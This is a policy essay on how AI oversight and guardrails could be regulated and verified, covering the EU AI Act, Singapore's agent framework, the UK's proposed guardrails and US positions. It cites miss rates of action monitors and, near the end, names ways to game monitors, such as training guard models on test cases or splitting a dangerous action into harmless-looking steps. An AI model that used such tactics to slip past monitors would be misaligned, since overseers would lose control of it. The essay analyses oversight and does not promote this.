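Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override a system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The article does not require anyone to measure whether this oversight works. Anthropic's paid testers had a button for refusing dangerous commands and still approved 86% of them. A regulator who inspected only the interface would have seen the button but not the approval rate, so it would be better to ask how overseers responded to dangerous requests planted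 as a test.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to attempts to exploit the system's weaknesses. It leaves the details to technical standards, which were not finished by their original deadline in 2025. The Act carries large fines, but without those standards a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a 7% miss rate is appropriate.

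Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, addresses guardrails more directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test the agent before and after deployment. A developer could turn much of this advice into a checklist, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't set acceptable error rates.

### The UK's guardrails and the American objection

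The four guardrails that Burnham proposed in November are goals for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street words them roughly as follows:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

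These promises are worded so loosely that no developer could break them. "Quickly" might mean an hour or a year, and almost any system does what people want some of the time. The UK government's domestic bill on cyber security is more precise. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that don't comply. An agreement on AI incidents could copy that rule almost word for word.

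The UK's AI Security Institute is supposed to supply some of the missing detail. Downing Street said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. If they include a reporting deadline and a definition of an incident, governments will have something to negotiate over. Burnham has warned that the tipping point is already here. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, a year after that warning.

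Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. His administration treats winning the AI race against China as a top economic and security priority, and on that view it would be a mistake to limit American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei also doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, which is partly why he opposes a halt to AI development, but he supports regulation.

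The disagreement depends largely on verification. If American companies can't tell whether their domestic competitors have slowed down, as OpenAI complains, governments will find it even harder to tell whether a foreign laboratory has. This is a serious argument against an unverified treaty, but a much weaker one against requirements that would be useful even if no other country adopted them, such as checking that a test machine is offline.

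American policy is also less hostile to oversight than Trump's remark suggests. The White House and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In June, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity. It asks companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

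A month is enough to run many existing fixed tests, but it may be too short for testers to learn how a new guardrail works and adapt their attacks to it, especially since the best-defended models have been taking longer to break into. The government also needs people to do the testing, and the US counterpart of the UK institute receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That makes Amodei's suggestion of licensed private auditors look more practical, although the government would still need enough expertise to judge the auditors.

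### Whether to set fixed numbers

Many of these promises would be easier to check if they included numerical limits. For example, a regulator could require that a check on agents' actions miss at most 5% of forbidden actions and wrongly block at most 1% of permitted ones. Anthropic's automatic check, with its reported miss rate of 17% in March, would have failed that requirement, and no one would have needed to debate what "robust" means. Shared limits would also address OpenAI's complaint, because each company would know what its competitors had to achieve.

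But setting a numerical limit may be premature if experts don't agree on how to measure the miss rate. Claude Code's check missed 7% of synthetic attacks in one test and 81% of dangerous actions in another, because the testers chose different cases and counted actions differently. A developer would learn very little from a 5% limit until the regulator said which cases to use. The limit might even put careful testers at a disadvantage. A company that tested its guardrail only on crude attacks could report 4% and pass, while a company with a better guardrail could test it on ambiguous requests, report 17% and fail.

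Companies can also improve the number without making their systems safer. They might train a guard model on the regulator's test cases, or split one dangerous action into several that each look harmless. Keeping the test cases secret would make this harder, but the regulator would need staff to write new cases regularly, and developers would have to trust that the cases were fair.

Even a well-chosen test threshold goes out of date. If a law had required models to pass the two prompt injection tests that OpenAI has since retired, almost every new model would now qualify, including ones that a patient attacker could still defeat. Legislators usually take longer to amend a law than AI companies take to release a model, so the thresholds should be in technical standards that an agency can revise.

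One compromise is to require developers to publish test results before the regulator sets a pass mark. Every developer would report its miss rate and false-block rate on a common set of cases, along with the number of cases and what the attacker knew. Customers could compare products immediately, and the regulator would learn what level is achievable. The risks are that the regulator never sets a pass mark, and that customers who can't judge the figures choose the cheapest product.

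Some controls are ready for a strict standard now because testing them doesn't require interpreting content. A test machine that is supposed to be offline should make no successful connections when someone checks it before a run. Every tool that can move money should pass through the gate, an expired credential should never work, and a stopped agent should take no further actions. An inspector could test these the same way at any company. A pass mark for spotting emails that reveal someone's illness will take longer, because people first have to agree on which emails reveal one.
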